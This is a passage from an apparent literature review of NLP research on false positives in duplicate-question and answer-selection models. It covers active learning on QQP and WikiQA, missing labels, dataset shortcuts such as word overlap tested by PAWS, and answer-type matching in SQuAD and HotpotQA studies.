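On the QQP test set, the bi-encoder trained with uncertainty sampling had a precision of 60.2% at 20% recall, with about 5,700 false positives, or one in 1.5 million pairs. When trained on the original data, the same bi-encoder had a precision of 29.3% and about 21,000 false positives, so the better data removed nearly three quarters of them. But a BERT cross-encoder trained on the original data had about 280,000 false positives at the same recall, so the data cannot be the only cause.

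Results improved less on WikiQA. At 20% recall, uncertainty sampling reached a precision of 32.4%, so about two thirds of the accepted sentences were still wrong according to the labels. This may be partly because the entire training pool had only 1,040 known answers. Even on QQP, average precision was 32.5%, so precision drops well below 60% when the model has to find most of the duplicates.

Some of these apparent errors were correct. The authors checked QQP development pairs by hand, labelling 50 apparent false positives from the bi-encoder trained with uncertainty sampling. These came from the nearby pairs, which BERT had placed closest together. Only 32% were real errors, and the rest were duplicates that Quora had not marked. Excluding the unmarked duplicates raised the bi-encoder's estimated precision at 20% recall from 55.1% to 79.3%. Counting them as correct matches means that about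 86% of the accepted pairs are true duplicates. In the same check on the cross-encoder, 72% of the apparent false positives were real errors.

The correction also raised the estimated precision of the bi-encoder trained on the original data from 28.4% to 41.4%, or to about 60% with the missed duplicates counted as correct. Only 36% of this model's apparent errors among the nearby pairs were real. Mussmann and colleagues considered its mistakes more reasonable than the cross-encoder's.

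The contrast was clearer in the random sample of other pairs, the group that includes most unrelated pairs. In this sample, the model trained on the original data accepted 12 pairs that Quora had labeled as non-matches, and eight of these were real errors. The model trained with uncertainty sampling accepted none. Twelve is a small number, and finding no errors in a sample does not prove that the full set has none. Still, this is the best evidence that choosing better training pairs removes the errors on unrelated questions in particular.

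### Duplicates that nobody has marked

Missing labels are a wider problem in question forums. Hoogeveen, Verspoor and Baldwin (2016), in *CQADupStack*, examined a dataset from twelve forums on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where experienced users mark duplicate questions. The marks were reliable. One author judged 600 marked pairs and, after looking at the forums' labels and reconsidering, disagreed with only two. However, she found six duplicates among 600 random unmarked pairs.

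Six out of 600 is 1%, which would mean about 39 million missing duplicates among the dataset's 3.9 billion pairs. That is hard to believe, since it comes to more than 300 for each question in the development and test sets. The sample is too small to extrapolate from in this way, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 3%.

The researchers learned more from pairs that were likely to be duplicates. If users have marked one question as a duplicate of two others, those two should be duplicates of each other, but often nobody has marked them. Of 112 such unmarked pairs, 68% were duplicates, 21% were not and 11% were uncertain. Mussmann and colleagues used the same reasoning to add nearly 80,000 matches to QQP. If QQP resembles Stack Exchange, some of those added matches are wrong. The error rate in QQP may well be lower, because Stack Exchange users also link loosely related questions to a single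 general post, whereas duplicates on Quora are supposed to have the same meaning.

Hoogeveen and colleagues also collected pairs for which three different search methods agreed on the top result. About 15% of the pairs they checked were unmarked duplicates. Together, the two approaches could increase the number of known duplicates by about 45%, with people labelling only 11,809 pairs.

Missing labels are therefore most common among pairs that look alike, and a good model gives these pairs its highest scores. As a model stops accepting unrelated pairs, unmarked duplicates make up a larger share of its apparent errors, and its measured precision falls further below its true precision. This may be why the correction was small for the cross-encoder and large for the bi-encoders.

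People also make the opposite mistake and flag questions as duplicates when they are not. *Detecting Misflagged Duplicate Questions in Community Question-Answering Archives* (Hoogeveen, Bennett and colleagues, 2018) describes a later dataset from the same forums, with about 49,000 pairs that users had flagged as duplicates. The community had reversed the decision for about 4% of them. In one case, a user asked about moving a game account from an Xbox 360 to a PlayStation 4, and others closed the question as a duplicate of one about moving an account from a PlayStation 3 to an Xbox 360. Mistakes like this blur the line between similar questions, but they are unlikely to teach a model that unrelated questions match.

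### Simulated labelling

Mussmann and colleagues did not collect new labels for training pairs in this experiment. When the model selected a pair, they looked up the label they had already imputed, which let them compare many methods without paying annotators for each. Every unmarked duplicate that the model selected therefore went into training as a non-match. Active learning tends to select the pairs most likely to be unmarked duplicates, so careful human labels might have produced a better model.

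Simulations also leave out some difficulties of human labelling. In *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning*, Margatina and Aletras (2023) point out that simulations treat all examples as equally quick to label, although examples that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. A team also cannot recover a labelling budget it has spent on a bad selection. Margatina and Aletras see reasons why simulations might exaggerate or understate the benefits of active learning, but suspect that understatement is more common.

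They also criticise papers that compare methods only after the last round, such as Mussmann and colleagues'. This is fair for the main results, though the paper's appendix plots the QQP development results for each round. They are also concerned that data chosen by one model may not suit another. Some of the benefit did carry over here, as the pairs that the bi-encoder chose raised a cross-encoder's average precision on QQP from 2.4% to 8.9%.

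### Later tests of active learning with rare matches

Few researchers have repeated the experiment under similar conditions. Silcock and Löwe, in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (October 2026), counted only two earlier studies of active learning with transformers where positives made up 1% of the data or less, and one of them was the work on QQP and WikiQA. *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors* (2026) also notes that work on active learning with large pretrained models had not systematically examined class imbalance or wrong labels, both of which are central to the QQP result.

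Silcock and Löwe's own experiments use single documents instead of pairs. They started with 100 labelled documents and used the model to select 1,000 more. Uncertainty sampling worked well on news articles. With a seed set that covered only part of the target class, it reached an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for random sampling. It did badly on the harder task of finding hate speech against religious groups. When all the hateful comments in the seed set were about Muslims, the final model found 2% of those about other religions, while the model trained with random sampling found 17%.

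The cause is a weakness of uncertainty sampling that could affect pairs as well. A model that has seen only one kind of positive may confidently reject other kinds, and uncertainty sampling then never selects them for labelling. A seed set of nearest neighbours likewise favours duplicates that resemble each other. Uncertainty sampling eventually found 70% of the matches in the QQP training pool, but average precision does not show what kinds of duplicates it missed. This problem causes missed matches rather than confident false positives, so it does not weaken the argument about negatives. It does make the method look less dependable on new tasks, particularly with a small labelling budget.

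Silcock and Löwe had more success on hate speech with discriminative active learning, which selects the documents that differ most from those already labelled. It found 55% of the comments about the other religions. *AnchorAL* (Lesci and Vlachos, 2024) picks a varied set of labelled examples from each class in every round and lets the model choose only among their nearest neighbours. Because the examples change from round to round, the search keeps moving to new parts of the data. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (Coleman, Chou and colleagues, 2020) had already used the neighbours of labelled examples to search 10 billion images. Its method matched a search of the full collection with up to 1,000 times less computation for selection. Lesci and Vlachos object that its set of candidates keeps growing and soon hardly changes between rounds.

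Results for search models are less encouraging. *Annotating Data for Fine-Tuning a Neural Ranker?* (2023) compared several active learning strategies for training a cross-encoder and two models that encode queries and passages separately. None consistently beat random selection. Some subsets did produce clearly better models, but the strategies could not identify them. This does not directly contradict the QQP result, because random sampling there found only one duplicate in 232,100 pairs. A random selection from data already assembled for training a search model should contain many more positives.

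The closest parallels come from record matching, the task of finding entries in two databases that refer to the same product, person or publication. *Deep Indexed Active Learning for Matching Heterogeneous Entity Representations* (2021) also treats all possible pairs of records as the pool, and trains the model that finds candidates together with the one that judges them. Karapiperis and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, instead keep the vectors fixed and train only a small classifier on top. In each round, they request labels for pairs with a probability near 0.5 and for pairs with a probability near 1, in effect combining uncertainty sampling with adaptive retrieval. They do this because uncertainty sampling alone can miss a confident false positive, whose score is far from 0.5.

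The combination worked better than uncertainty sampling in their tests. On Abt-Buy, a benchmark of product listings, it reached an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.65 for uncertainty sampling and 0.42 for random sampling. Mussmann and colleagues had found little or no advantage in labelling the surest pairs, but had not tried mixing them with uncertain ones. The typical false positive in Karapiperis and colleagues' work is also different, for example two device models from the same manufacturer. They do not train on unrelated pairs and rely on the pretrained encoder to keep unrelated records apart. Their system only scores pairs that a nearest-neighbour search has already selected, so the results cannot show whether the classifier would accept unrelated records.

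## The view that models rely on shared words and dataset artefacts

Another possible fault in the training data, besides missing pairs, is that the existing pairs contain shortcuts. Shared topic words, similar phrasing and traces of how Quora chose the pairs can all help a model predict the label without comparing meaning. The evidence that models use these shortcuts is strong for questions that share most of their words, but much weaker for unrelated questions with few words in common, such as those Mussmann and colleagues published.

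### Predicting labels without the text

Zhang and colleagues showed that a program can predict most QQP labels without reading the questions. They described each pair by three numbers: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second one does, and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. A random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) using only these numbers got 79.63% of the labels right on a test set where guessing gives 50%. It got only 68.20% right when it instead used 15 simple features of the text, such as the share of words in common and the difference in length. A neural network that read both questions got 82.58% right.

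The number of shared partners is the most useful of the three. It gives 79.66% by itself, while the two frequencies together give 74.75%. Two questions that occur often are usually duplicates, but a frequent question and a rare one usually are not. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the negatives Quora added later cause this pattern, because the "related questions" among them may occur only a few times in the dataset.

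Some of this signal may not be an accident of sampling, because duplicates form clusters. In *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) treated QQP as a network and inferred more than 114,000 additional matching pairs, using the same rule as Mussmann and colleagues. When two questions are duplicates of a third, the third is their shared partner. The random forest does not use the labels of the other pairs, but questions in the same cluster probably share many partners.

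A sentence-pair classifier receives only the two texts, so it cannot count a question's partners. It could still learn the pattern indirectly, if frequent questions have recognisable wording or if it memorises questions during training. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained a Siamese LSTM, in which the same recurrent network encodes each question separately and a small network then compares the two vectors. They paired each distinct training question with itself, making 517,970 pairs. All are duplicates by definition, but the model labelled about one in ten as non-duplicates. It tended to give lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset.

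The scores depended less on question frequency after Zhang and colleagues corrected the training data for the sampling pattern, so the pattern probably explains at least part of why rare questions score lower. Rare questions may be unusual in other ways, such as their wording, and this could also lower their scores.

### Reweighting the pairs

The correction gives more weight to pairs whose labels go against the pattern. Zhang and colleagues imagine someone building the dataset from a neutral population of pairs. For each pair drawn, the builder wants either a duplicate or a non-duplicate, and keeps the pair only if its label fits. The method assumes that frequencies and shared partners are unrelated to the label in the neutral population. It also assumes that what the builder wants depends only on these features, not on the pair's text or label.

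Let q be the share of duplicates among the dataset's pairs with given features, and π the share of duplicates in the neutral population. The probability that the builder wanted a duplicate is then

P(wanted a duplicate) = (1 − π)q / [(1 − π)q + π(1 − q)]

A duplicate gets a weight of 1 divided by this probability, and a non-duplicate gets 1 divided by the probability that the builder wanted a non-duplicate. For example, if π is 0.5 and q is 0.9, the probability is 0.9, so duplicates with these features get a weight of 1.11 and non-duplicates get a weight of 10. Out of 100 such pairs, the 90 duplicates and the 10 non-duplicates each have a total weight of 100, so the features no longer predict the label.

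The table gives the Siamese LSTM's accuracy with and without reweighted training. MSRP and SICK are other collections of sentence pairs, built without Quora's sampling method.

| | QQP test | QQP test, reweighted | Identical questions | MSRP | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing features only | 79.63% | 54.40% | – | – | – |
| LSTM, usual training | 83.97% | 78.76% | 89.46% | 51.94% | 64.95% |
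| LSTM, reweighted training | 82.90% | 80.11% | 92.62% | 56.77% | 66.05% |

The pairing features lose most of their advantage on the reweighted test set, where always giving the more common label would score 51.62%. Some of the advantage remains because the weights are hard to estimate. When a probability is close to zero, a small error in it changes the weight greatly, and the largest weight was 4,953 times the average. Reweighted training made the model slightly worse on the ordinary test and better on the other four, as one would expect if the usual model had been using the shortcut. The gains are modest, though. About two thirds of the MSRP pairs are paraphrases, so always answering "yes" would beat both versions of the model there.

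The assumption about the builder is doubtful for QQP. Quora's choice of related questions depended on the text, and an unrelated pair had almost no chance of being included, whatever its frequencies. Mussmann and colleagues object to reweighting for this reason, since a weight multiplies the penalty on a pair in the training data and so cannot make up for kinds of pair that are missing from it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how far their assumptions hold for QQP, or how closely the neutral population resembles real use.

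### PAWS and shared words

Shared words, unlike frequencies, are a cue that is directly available in a model's input. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) reports that about 1,000 pairs in QQP consist of the same words in a different order, and that only 20% of them are non-duplicates. QQP therefore has few examples that would teach a model that a flight from New York to Florida differs from one from Florida to New York.

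PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) is a dataset designed to test for this. A program tags each word of a sentence by type, such as adjective or place name, and swaps words of the same type, so "Can a bad person become good?" turns into "Can a good person become bad?" It keeps the new sentence only if a language model scores it as about as natural as the original. People then corrected or rejected awkward sentences, and five annotators judged whether the two versions meant the same thing. The final dataset includes only pairs on which at least four annotators agreed. The part based on Quora questions has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases. A larger part uses sentences from Wikipedia and adds paraphrases made by translating sentences into German and back.

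BERT fine-tuned on QQP had an accuracy of 90.5% on QQP but only 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. *Pointwise Paraphrase Appraisal is Potentially Problematic* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2020) reports a similar PAWS-Quora accuracy of 32.94%, and *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) reports 32.2%.

A model that accepts every pair scores only about 30% on PAWS, because most of the pairs are non-paraphrases, so these accuracies do not mean that BERT had the answers backwards. Chen and colleagues tested a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and it got an accuracy of 28.21% and an F1 of 44.01%, exactly what a model would get by always answering "yes" if 28.21% of the test pairs were paraphrases. If that is the share of paraphrases, BERT's accuracy and its F1 of 42.68% imply that it could not tell the two kinds of pair apart, since it accepted about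 89% of the non-paraphrases and almost the same share of the paraphrases.

BERT can learn the difference from examples. When Zhang, Baldridge and He added about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, BERT's accuracy rose to 85.0% on PAWS and stayed at 90.5% on QQP. The bag-of-words model reached only 30.0% on PAWS, since it has no access to word order.

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, looked at how many counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut a model needs in training. They counted only 247 non-duplicates with identical words among QQP's 364,000 training pairs. Even after 20 passes over the data, far more than usual, BERT and RoBERTa models scored between 36% and 43% on PAWS. The models did better on a similar test for a related task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another,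 because the training data contained pairs that contradicted the shortcut. When Tu and colleagues removed those pairs, most of the pretrained models fell to about the level of guessing. Removing the same number of random pairs did not cause this drop.

The shortcut view and the missing-pairs view overlap. A model learns to accept pairs with the same words because the training data contain too few counterexamples, just as they contain too few unrelated pairs. But the two views predict different errors. If shared words are the cause, the false positives should be pairs that share many words.

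### Over-predicting paraphrase: PARAPHRASUS

Training on PAWS does not make a model generally better at recognising paraphrases. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tests this with a benchmark of ten datasets. Five contain no paraphrases, only pairs of sentences that contradict each other, pairs where neither sentence follows from the other, and pairs that people rated as no more than moderately similar. Two others contain only paraphrases. Michail and colleagues tested XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT trained here on the Wikipedia part of PAWS, and Llama 3 8B, a small general-purpose language model from 2024. They asked Llama whether two sentences were "paraphrases" or, in another prompt, "semantically equivalent".

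They also replaced one sentence in some of XLM-R's negative training pairs with a random sentence. The table shows average error rates on the datasets with no paraphrases and on those with only paraphrases.

| Model | Non-paraphrases accepted | Paraphrases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, original PAWS negatives | 30.0% | 18.3% |
| XLM-R, 25% of negatives random | 27.0% | 18.0% |
| XLM-R, 50% random | 38.1% | 8.4% |
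| XLM-R, 75% random | 69.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, "paraphrases" | 9.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, "semantically equivalent" | 1.2% | 41.0% |

XLM-R accepted 30% of the non-paraphrases, although its error rate on PAWS was only 15.2%. Llama, with the simpler prompt, produced far fewer false positives but got 44.7% of the PAWS pairs wrong. So a good score on PAWS is a poor guide to how often a model over-predicts paraphrase. Michail and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that XLM-R had adapted too closely to how PAWS was made. Nearly all PAWS pairs share most of their words, so the model may never have had to learn that sentences with different content do not match.

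Adding random negatives helped a little at 25% but did great damage at 75%. They replaced word-swapped negatives, so at 75% most of the negatives were easy to reject, and the model could do well by accepting anything on the same topic. In the 2020 experiments, however, random negatives improved the results on all pairs. The results probably differ because most of the non-paraphrases in PARAPHRASUS are related sentences, whereas nearly all the pairs in an all-pairs test are unrelated. Random negatives seem to help with unrelated pairs, but a model that sees little else will accept near misses.

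### Shuffling, masking and inserting words

PAWS shows that models ignore word order when it matters. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the words of the first question in ordinary QQP pairs, half of them duplicates, that BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT had classified correctly. The models kept 83.19% of their predictions, and their average confidence fell only from 0.98 to 0.96. Even if every non-duplicate kept its label, the models must still have classified at least 66% of the duplicates as duplicates after the shuffling.

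A person can often guess what a scrambled question meant, so keeping the label is not always a mistake. Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns, which usually changes the meaning. One swap turned a question about how smoking marijuana causes lung cancer into one about how "smoking cancer" causes "lung marijuana". The models kept 86.90% of their predictions, so they still labelled at least 74% of the former duplicates as duplicates. *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (2021) likewise found that models of this type make highly confident predictions on meaningless text.

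To see which words mattered, Pham and colleagues used LIME, a method that hides random words and records how much the model's confidence falls when each word is missing. In the smoking example, "marijuana" and "cancer" contributed most to the prediction. On QQP and three other tasks, shuffling the surrounding words hardly changed each word's importance. This fits a model that matches topic words between the two questions. However, the researchers applied LIME only to correct predictions that had stayed the same under five different shuffles, which favours examples where word order matters little.

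Shi and Huang (2019) ran the closest test to the case of unrelated questions in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*. They combined the first question of one QQP pair with the second question of another, which normally gives two unrelated questions. BERT correctly rejected 99.6% of these combinations. They then replaced words in both questions with the same new words. In one combination, the first question asked how to get a Gmail account back and the second asked which school management software was best. After the change, both questions contained "credit" and "score", but the first still asked how to get something back and the second still asked what was best.

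When a search procedure chose the words most likely to cause errors, BERT classified only 14.8% of the pairs as non-matches. Some of the modified pairs may have become real matches, but in a sample of those BERT misclassified, human judges still considered 88% to be non-matches. Fine-tuning on a mixture with about 10% modified pairs raised BERT's accuracy on new modified pairs to 79.0% and lowered its accuracy on ordinary QQP pairs by about one point.

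A few shared content words can be enough for a model to accept two questions that ask for different things, even when the phrasing around those words differs, as it did in Shi and Huang's test. They did not test questions with the same phrasing but different topics. That would show whether a shared template such as "How do I" can cause a false positive by itself, as it may have done for the questions about seasonal affective disorder and a "puberty problem".

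### Unrelated questions with few shared words

Shared words explain the PAWS errors well, but not the strangest of the 2020 examples. The question about the year 10000 and the one about 2,000-rupee notes have no words in common. The seasonal affective disorder pair shares only "How do I". If a model had learned that more shared words make a match more likely, it should give both pairs low scores. Reliance on shared words better explains why models correctly reject nearly all unrelated pairs than why they accept a few.

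Differences in length do not explain much of the problem either. Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Length Divergence Bias of Textual Matching Models*, found that pairs whose two texts differ greatly in length are more often negatives in QQP and three other datasets, and that models recognise fewer true matches among such pairs. But removing the cue from the QQP test set lowered the accuracy of four models by only 0.6 to 1.5 points. In the pair about the year 10000 and the banknotes, one question is more than twice as long as the other, so relying on length would also make a model more likely to reject the pair.

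Some natural false positives probably result from shared words. Among 8.5 billion pairs, many unrelated questions will share a content word or two by chance, and both published WikiQA errors repeat a word from the question. Mussmann and colleagues did not report how many words the questions in their false positives had in common, so we don't know what proportion of the errors this explains. Applying LIME to these errors could show whether the score falls when the shared words are hidden.

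A model can confidently accept a text as a duplicate of a question when the two share no content words. Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, used a program to search for texts that a RoBERTa model trained on QQP would accept as duplicates of a given question. They barred the program from using the question's content words and at least 500 other words that the model scored as most similar to the question. The search still succeeded for 97.3% of the questions. The model's average score was 0.98, compared with 0.90 for real duplicates. Most of these texts are nonsense, but the program also succeeded for 88.8% of the questions when it had to write fairly fluent text.

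The ban did not remove every related word. For instance, a text generated for a question about cannabis oil contained "marijuana", so the model may have been matching topics through synonyms. These texts also came from a deliberate search, so they prove that such errors exist but not that they are common among real questions.

Song and colleagues also found that the errors depend on the model. They generated texts to fool a BERT model trained on MSRP and tested them on other models trained on the same data. Of the unrestricted texts, 64.5% also fooled a second BERT model, but none fooled RoBERTa. If a shortcut in the dataset were the main cause, at least some of these texts should have fooled RoBERTa too. The search may have exploited peculiarities of BERT, so the result does not rule out shortcuts as a cause of errors on natural text. But it suggests that some false positives come from how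 a particular pretrained model represents text, which neither reweighting nor a test like PAWS would reveal.

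## The view that models match answer types instead of answers

Mussmann and colleagues explained the limestone and gravy errors by answer type, the kind of thing a question asks for. On this view, a WikiQA model infers from "where" that the answer is a place, finds a place in the sentence and accepts the pair without checking whether the sentence is about limestone. Studies of reading comprehension show that models rely on answer types, but usually together with words that the question and the text share. The WikiQA errors also contain both cues, and no published test seems to separate their effects in a model trained on WikiQA.

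### Why WikiQA rewards type matching

All the candidate sentences for a WikiQA question come from one article and carry its title, so the correct sentence can often be identified by answer type but rarely by subject. For "Who wrote second Corinthians?", only the correct sentence names an author, so looking for a person is enough to find it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang noted in *Know What You Don't Know* (2018) that wrong sentences in WikiQA are not guaranteed to contain a plausible answer, meaning one of the type the question asks for.

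Answer types are more useful for some questions than for others. Yang and colleagues sorted the WikiQA questions with a classifier and found that 12% ask about a location, 16% about people and 22% about a number. Another 36% ask for a description or definition. The type helps less with these because almost any sentence in an article's summary describes something.

A simple scoring rule illustrates why training might not teach a model to check the subject. Suppose the raw score of a pair is

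s = a·T + b·S + c

where T is 1 if the sentence contains something of the right type, S is 1 if it is about the right subject, and both are otherwise 0. If S is 1 for every training pair, only the sum b + c affects the training penalty. Say that training arrives at a = 4 and b + c = −2. A sentence with the right type then gets a score of 2, or a probability of 0.88, and any other sentence gets −2, or 0.12. A model with b = 0 and c = −2 fits the training data exactly as well as one with b = 6 and c = −8. But when a sentence has the right type and the wrong subject, the model with b = 0 gives it 0.88 and the other gives it 0.02.

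Real models are more complicated, and their earlier training on general text probably helps them detect a change of subject. Still, the rule fits the finding that random negatives, which mostly come from other articles, improved the bi-encoder's results on WikiQA.

Type matching by itself would cause far more errors than the models made. About 76 of the 633 test questions probably ask about a location. If only one in twenty of the 29,258 sentences mentions a place, a model that accepted every such sentence would make more than 110,000 errors on these questions alone. At 20% recall, even ALBERT, the least precise model, accepted only about 8,000 wrong sentences across all the questions. The models must therefore require something besides the right type, such as similar wording or a related topic.

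### Type and context in reading comprehension

In reading comprehension, a model has to find the answer to a question in a given passage. Much of the research uses SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. These studies also report an F1 score, but here it measures how much the words of the predicted answer overlap with those of the correct one.

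Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, argued that a model could answer many of these questions with a simple rule, which is to choose a phrase of the expected type that is close to important words from the question. For example, one question asks when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church, and the passage gives the church's name followed by "(1688-1692)". A model can answer correctly by picking the date nearest the church's name, even if it has not understood how the passage connects the church with building activity.

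They built the rule into a small neural network that scores each phrase of up to ten words by adding two parts:

g = g_type + g_context

The type score compares the phrase with the question word, or with the noun phrase after "what" or "which". The context score depends on how many question words, or similar words, occur within 5, 10 and 20 words on either side. This network had an F1 of 56.2% on the SQuAD development set. A second model, FastQA, reads the passage in order, with markers on the words that also occur in the question. It had an F1 of 77.1% on the test set, close to the 77.9% of the best single model on the leaderboard at the time.

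FastQA depended heavily on markers showing where the question's words appeared in the passage. A similar network without them had an F1 of 58.2%, and adding the simplest kind of marker raised it to 71.8%. The network evidently needed this information as well as the expected answer type.

Weissenborn and colleagues examined 55 of FastQA's errors and attributed about 35 to applying the rule too simply. For example, one question asks for the date of Fresno's record low temperature, and the passage gives the date of the record high just before it. The rule also fit 44 of 50 correct answers, but this is weaker evidence that the model uses it, because a correct answer nearly always has the right type and is often near the question's words, however the model finds it.

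### Adding a sentence with a false answer

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models by adding a misleading sentence to the end of each SQuAD paragraph. Their program first changed the question, replacing names and numbers with similar ones and other words with their opposites. For example, "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" became "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" The program then picked a false answer of the same type as the real one, from a list covering 26 types, and combined it with the changed question to make a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Crowdworkers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the real answer.

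Across 16 published models, average F1 fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. Jia and Liang examined four of the models and found that 96.6% of the new errors were phrases from the added sentence. In 75 of 100 failures of one model, the added sentence had changed a name. These models therefore often accepted an answer of the right type about the wrong person, place or organisation. Human F1 fell only from 92.6% to 89.2% when the program added a sentence chosen at random from those the crowdworkers had approved.

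The added sentences also repeat much of the question's wording, so they do not isolate the effect of answer type. Jia and Liang's other tests help separate the two effects. In one, a search procedure assembled ten words, often taken from the question, into gibberish meant to mislead a particular model. In another, the search could use only common English words. The table gives average F1 for the four main models.

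| Text added to the paragraph | False answer of the right type | Words from the question | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76% |
| One approved sentence, at random | Yes | Many | 43% |
| The most misleading approved sentence | Yes | Many | 31% |
| Gibberish, any of the question's words allowed | Not deliberately | Many | 7% |
| Gibberish, common words only | Not deliberately | Only common ones | 46% |

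The lower score shows that a model can fail without a false answer of the right type. It does not show that question words are more misleading than false answers, because the search for gibberish could query a model thousands of times.

Question length mattered too. Of the questions that one model still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those it got wrong. Jia and Liang explain that when a question is short, changing one word can leave the added sentence with little in common with the question. The sentence still contains a false answer of the right type, but it misleads the model less often.

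Training on such sentences raised one model's F1 on the altered paragraphs from 34.8% to 70.4%. But when Jia and Liang used different false answers and put the added sentence at the start of the paragraph, the retrained model reached only 39.2%, compared with 34.3% without retraining. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual false answers.

### Questions without an answer

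Every question in the original SQuAD has an answer in its paragraph, so a model only has to choose the best phrase. A sentence-pair classifier has to decide whether there is an answer. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang added this decision in SQuAD 2.0, for which crowdworkers wrote 53,775 unanswerable questions. Each question had to be relevant to its paragraph, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible answer of the right type. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the name of the treaty, and the plausible answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act.

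The best of three models had an F1 of 66.3% on the test set, compared with 89.5% for people. Never answering would score 48.9%. A model of the same design scored 85.8% on the original SQuAD.

Rajpurkar and colleagues also created easier unanswerable questions by pairing existing questions with other paragraphs from the same article. The best model scored 83.0% on a development set with these questions and 67.6% on SQuAD 2.0. The other paragraphs often had little to do with the question and did not always contain a plausible answer, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to answer type. WikiQA's negatives also come from the right article and often lack a plausible answer, so a model can do well on them without learning to reject a false answer of the right type.

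When the best model answered an unanswerable question, its answer exactly matched the crowdworker's plausible answer in 54.9% of cases, compared with 46.4% for people. People made fewer errors overall, but a phrase of the right type misled them in much the same way, so the 54.9% does not show a weakness peculiar to models.

These SQuAD 2.0 questions are about the same subject as their paragraphs, and only a detail makes each one unanswerable. The limestone and gravy errors from WikiQA pair a question with a sentence about a different subject, which should be easier to detect.

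### Multi-hop questions

A multi-hop question is meant to require facts from more than one passage. HotpotQA, a dataset of such questions, provides ten paragraphs for each, two with the necessary facts and eight distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a BERT model that reads each paragraph separately. The model scores how likely each paragraph is to contain no answer, then takes its answer from the paragraph with the lowest score. This makes it more like an answer-selection model than the SQuAD systems are.

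The model cannot combine facts from two paragraphs, yet its F1 was 67.08%, close to the 69.76% of the best system at the time. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. Only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so the model can find the answer without knowing which animal lives in the reserve. Min and colleagues examined a sample of 100 questions that link two paragraphs. They judged that 35 could be answered from one paragraph because the distractors were weak, mostly because too few of them matched the answer type.

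They then cut each question down to its first five words, starting with the question word. A question about the government position held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in a film becomes "What government position was held". Although cuts like this can remove details such as the woman and the film, F1 fell only to 52.13%. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a model can often find the answer without knowing the full subject of the question. The model can do this because the dataset narrows the choice to ten paragraphs and some shortened questions still contain part of their subject.

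The weakness showed when the distractors were harder. Min and colleagues took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs whose words best matched each question and used as distractors the eight that the model rated most likely to contain an answer. These are confident false positives of a kind, and they lowered F1 to 46.84%. When all the candidates also had to be about the same type of thing as the paragraphs with the facts, F1 fell to 40.73%. Most of the drop came before the type filter was added, though the model's ratings may already have favoured paragraphs of the right type.

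Retraining on distractors chosen by the model raised F1 on the type-matched test to 58.42% but lowered it on the original distractors to 59.12%. The retrained model still read only one paragraph at a time, so it must have used other cues instead of combining facts across paragraphs.

### Type matching compared with other shortcuts

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) compared type matching with two other shortcuts: taking the answer from the first sentence of the passage, and taking it from the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. They trained BERT and RoBERTa on questions that all three shortcuts could solve, then tested them on questions that only one could solve. The models did best when only the first-sentence shortcut worked, so type matching was not the shortcut they relied on most.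 They seemed to have learned a mixture of all three.

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each shortcut is to learn by counting the bits needed to encode the correct answers while the model learns from them. Fewer bits mean faster learning. BERT on SQuAD needed 4,650 bits for the first sentence, 4,940 for shared words and 5,750 for answer type. On another dataset, Natural Questions, answer type needed slightly fewer bits than shared words (11,760 compared with 12,240).

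Training on counterexamples did not remove the effect. A counterexample to type matching is a passage with at least two names of the right type, so that type alone cannot identify the answer. Shinoda and colleagues varied the share of counterexamples in a training set of 5,000 questions. Once the share reached 70%, BERT did equally well on questions that the first-sentence shortcut could and could not solve. But at almost every share, it did better on questions that type matching could solve than on those it could not. They conclude that changing the mix of training examples is not enough, but passages with several possible answers may be harder for any reader.

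*Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) reports a similar gap. BERT and an older model did much better on questions with a shortcut than on questions without one, even when all their training questions required recognising a paraphrase. The paper suggests that the models were guessing among the names that fitted the question word.

### Type-matched distractors for language models

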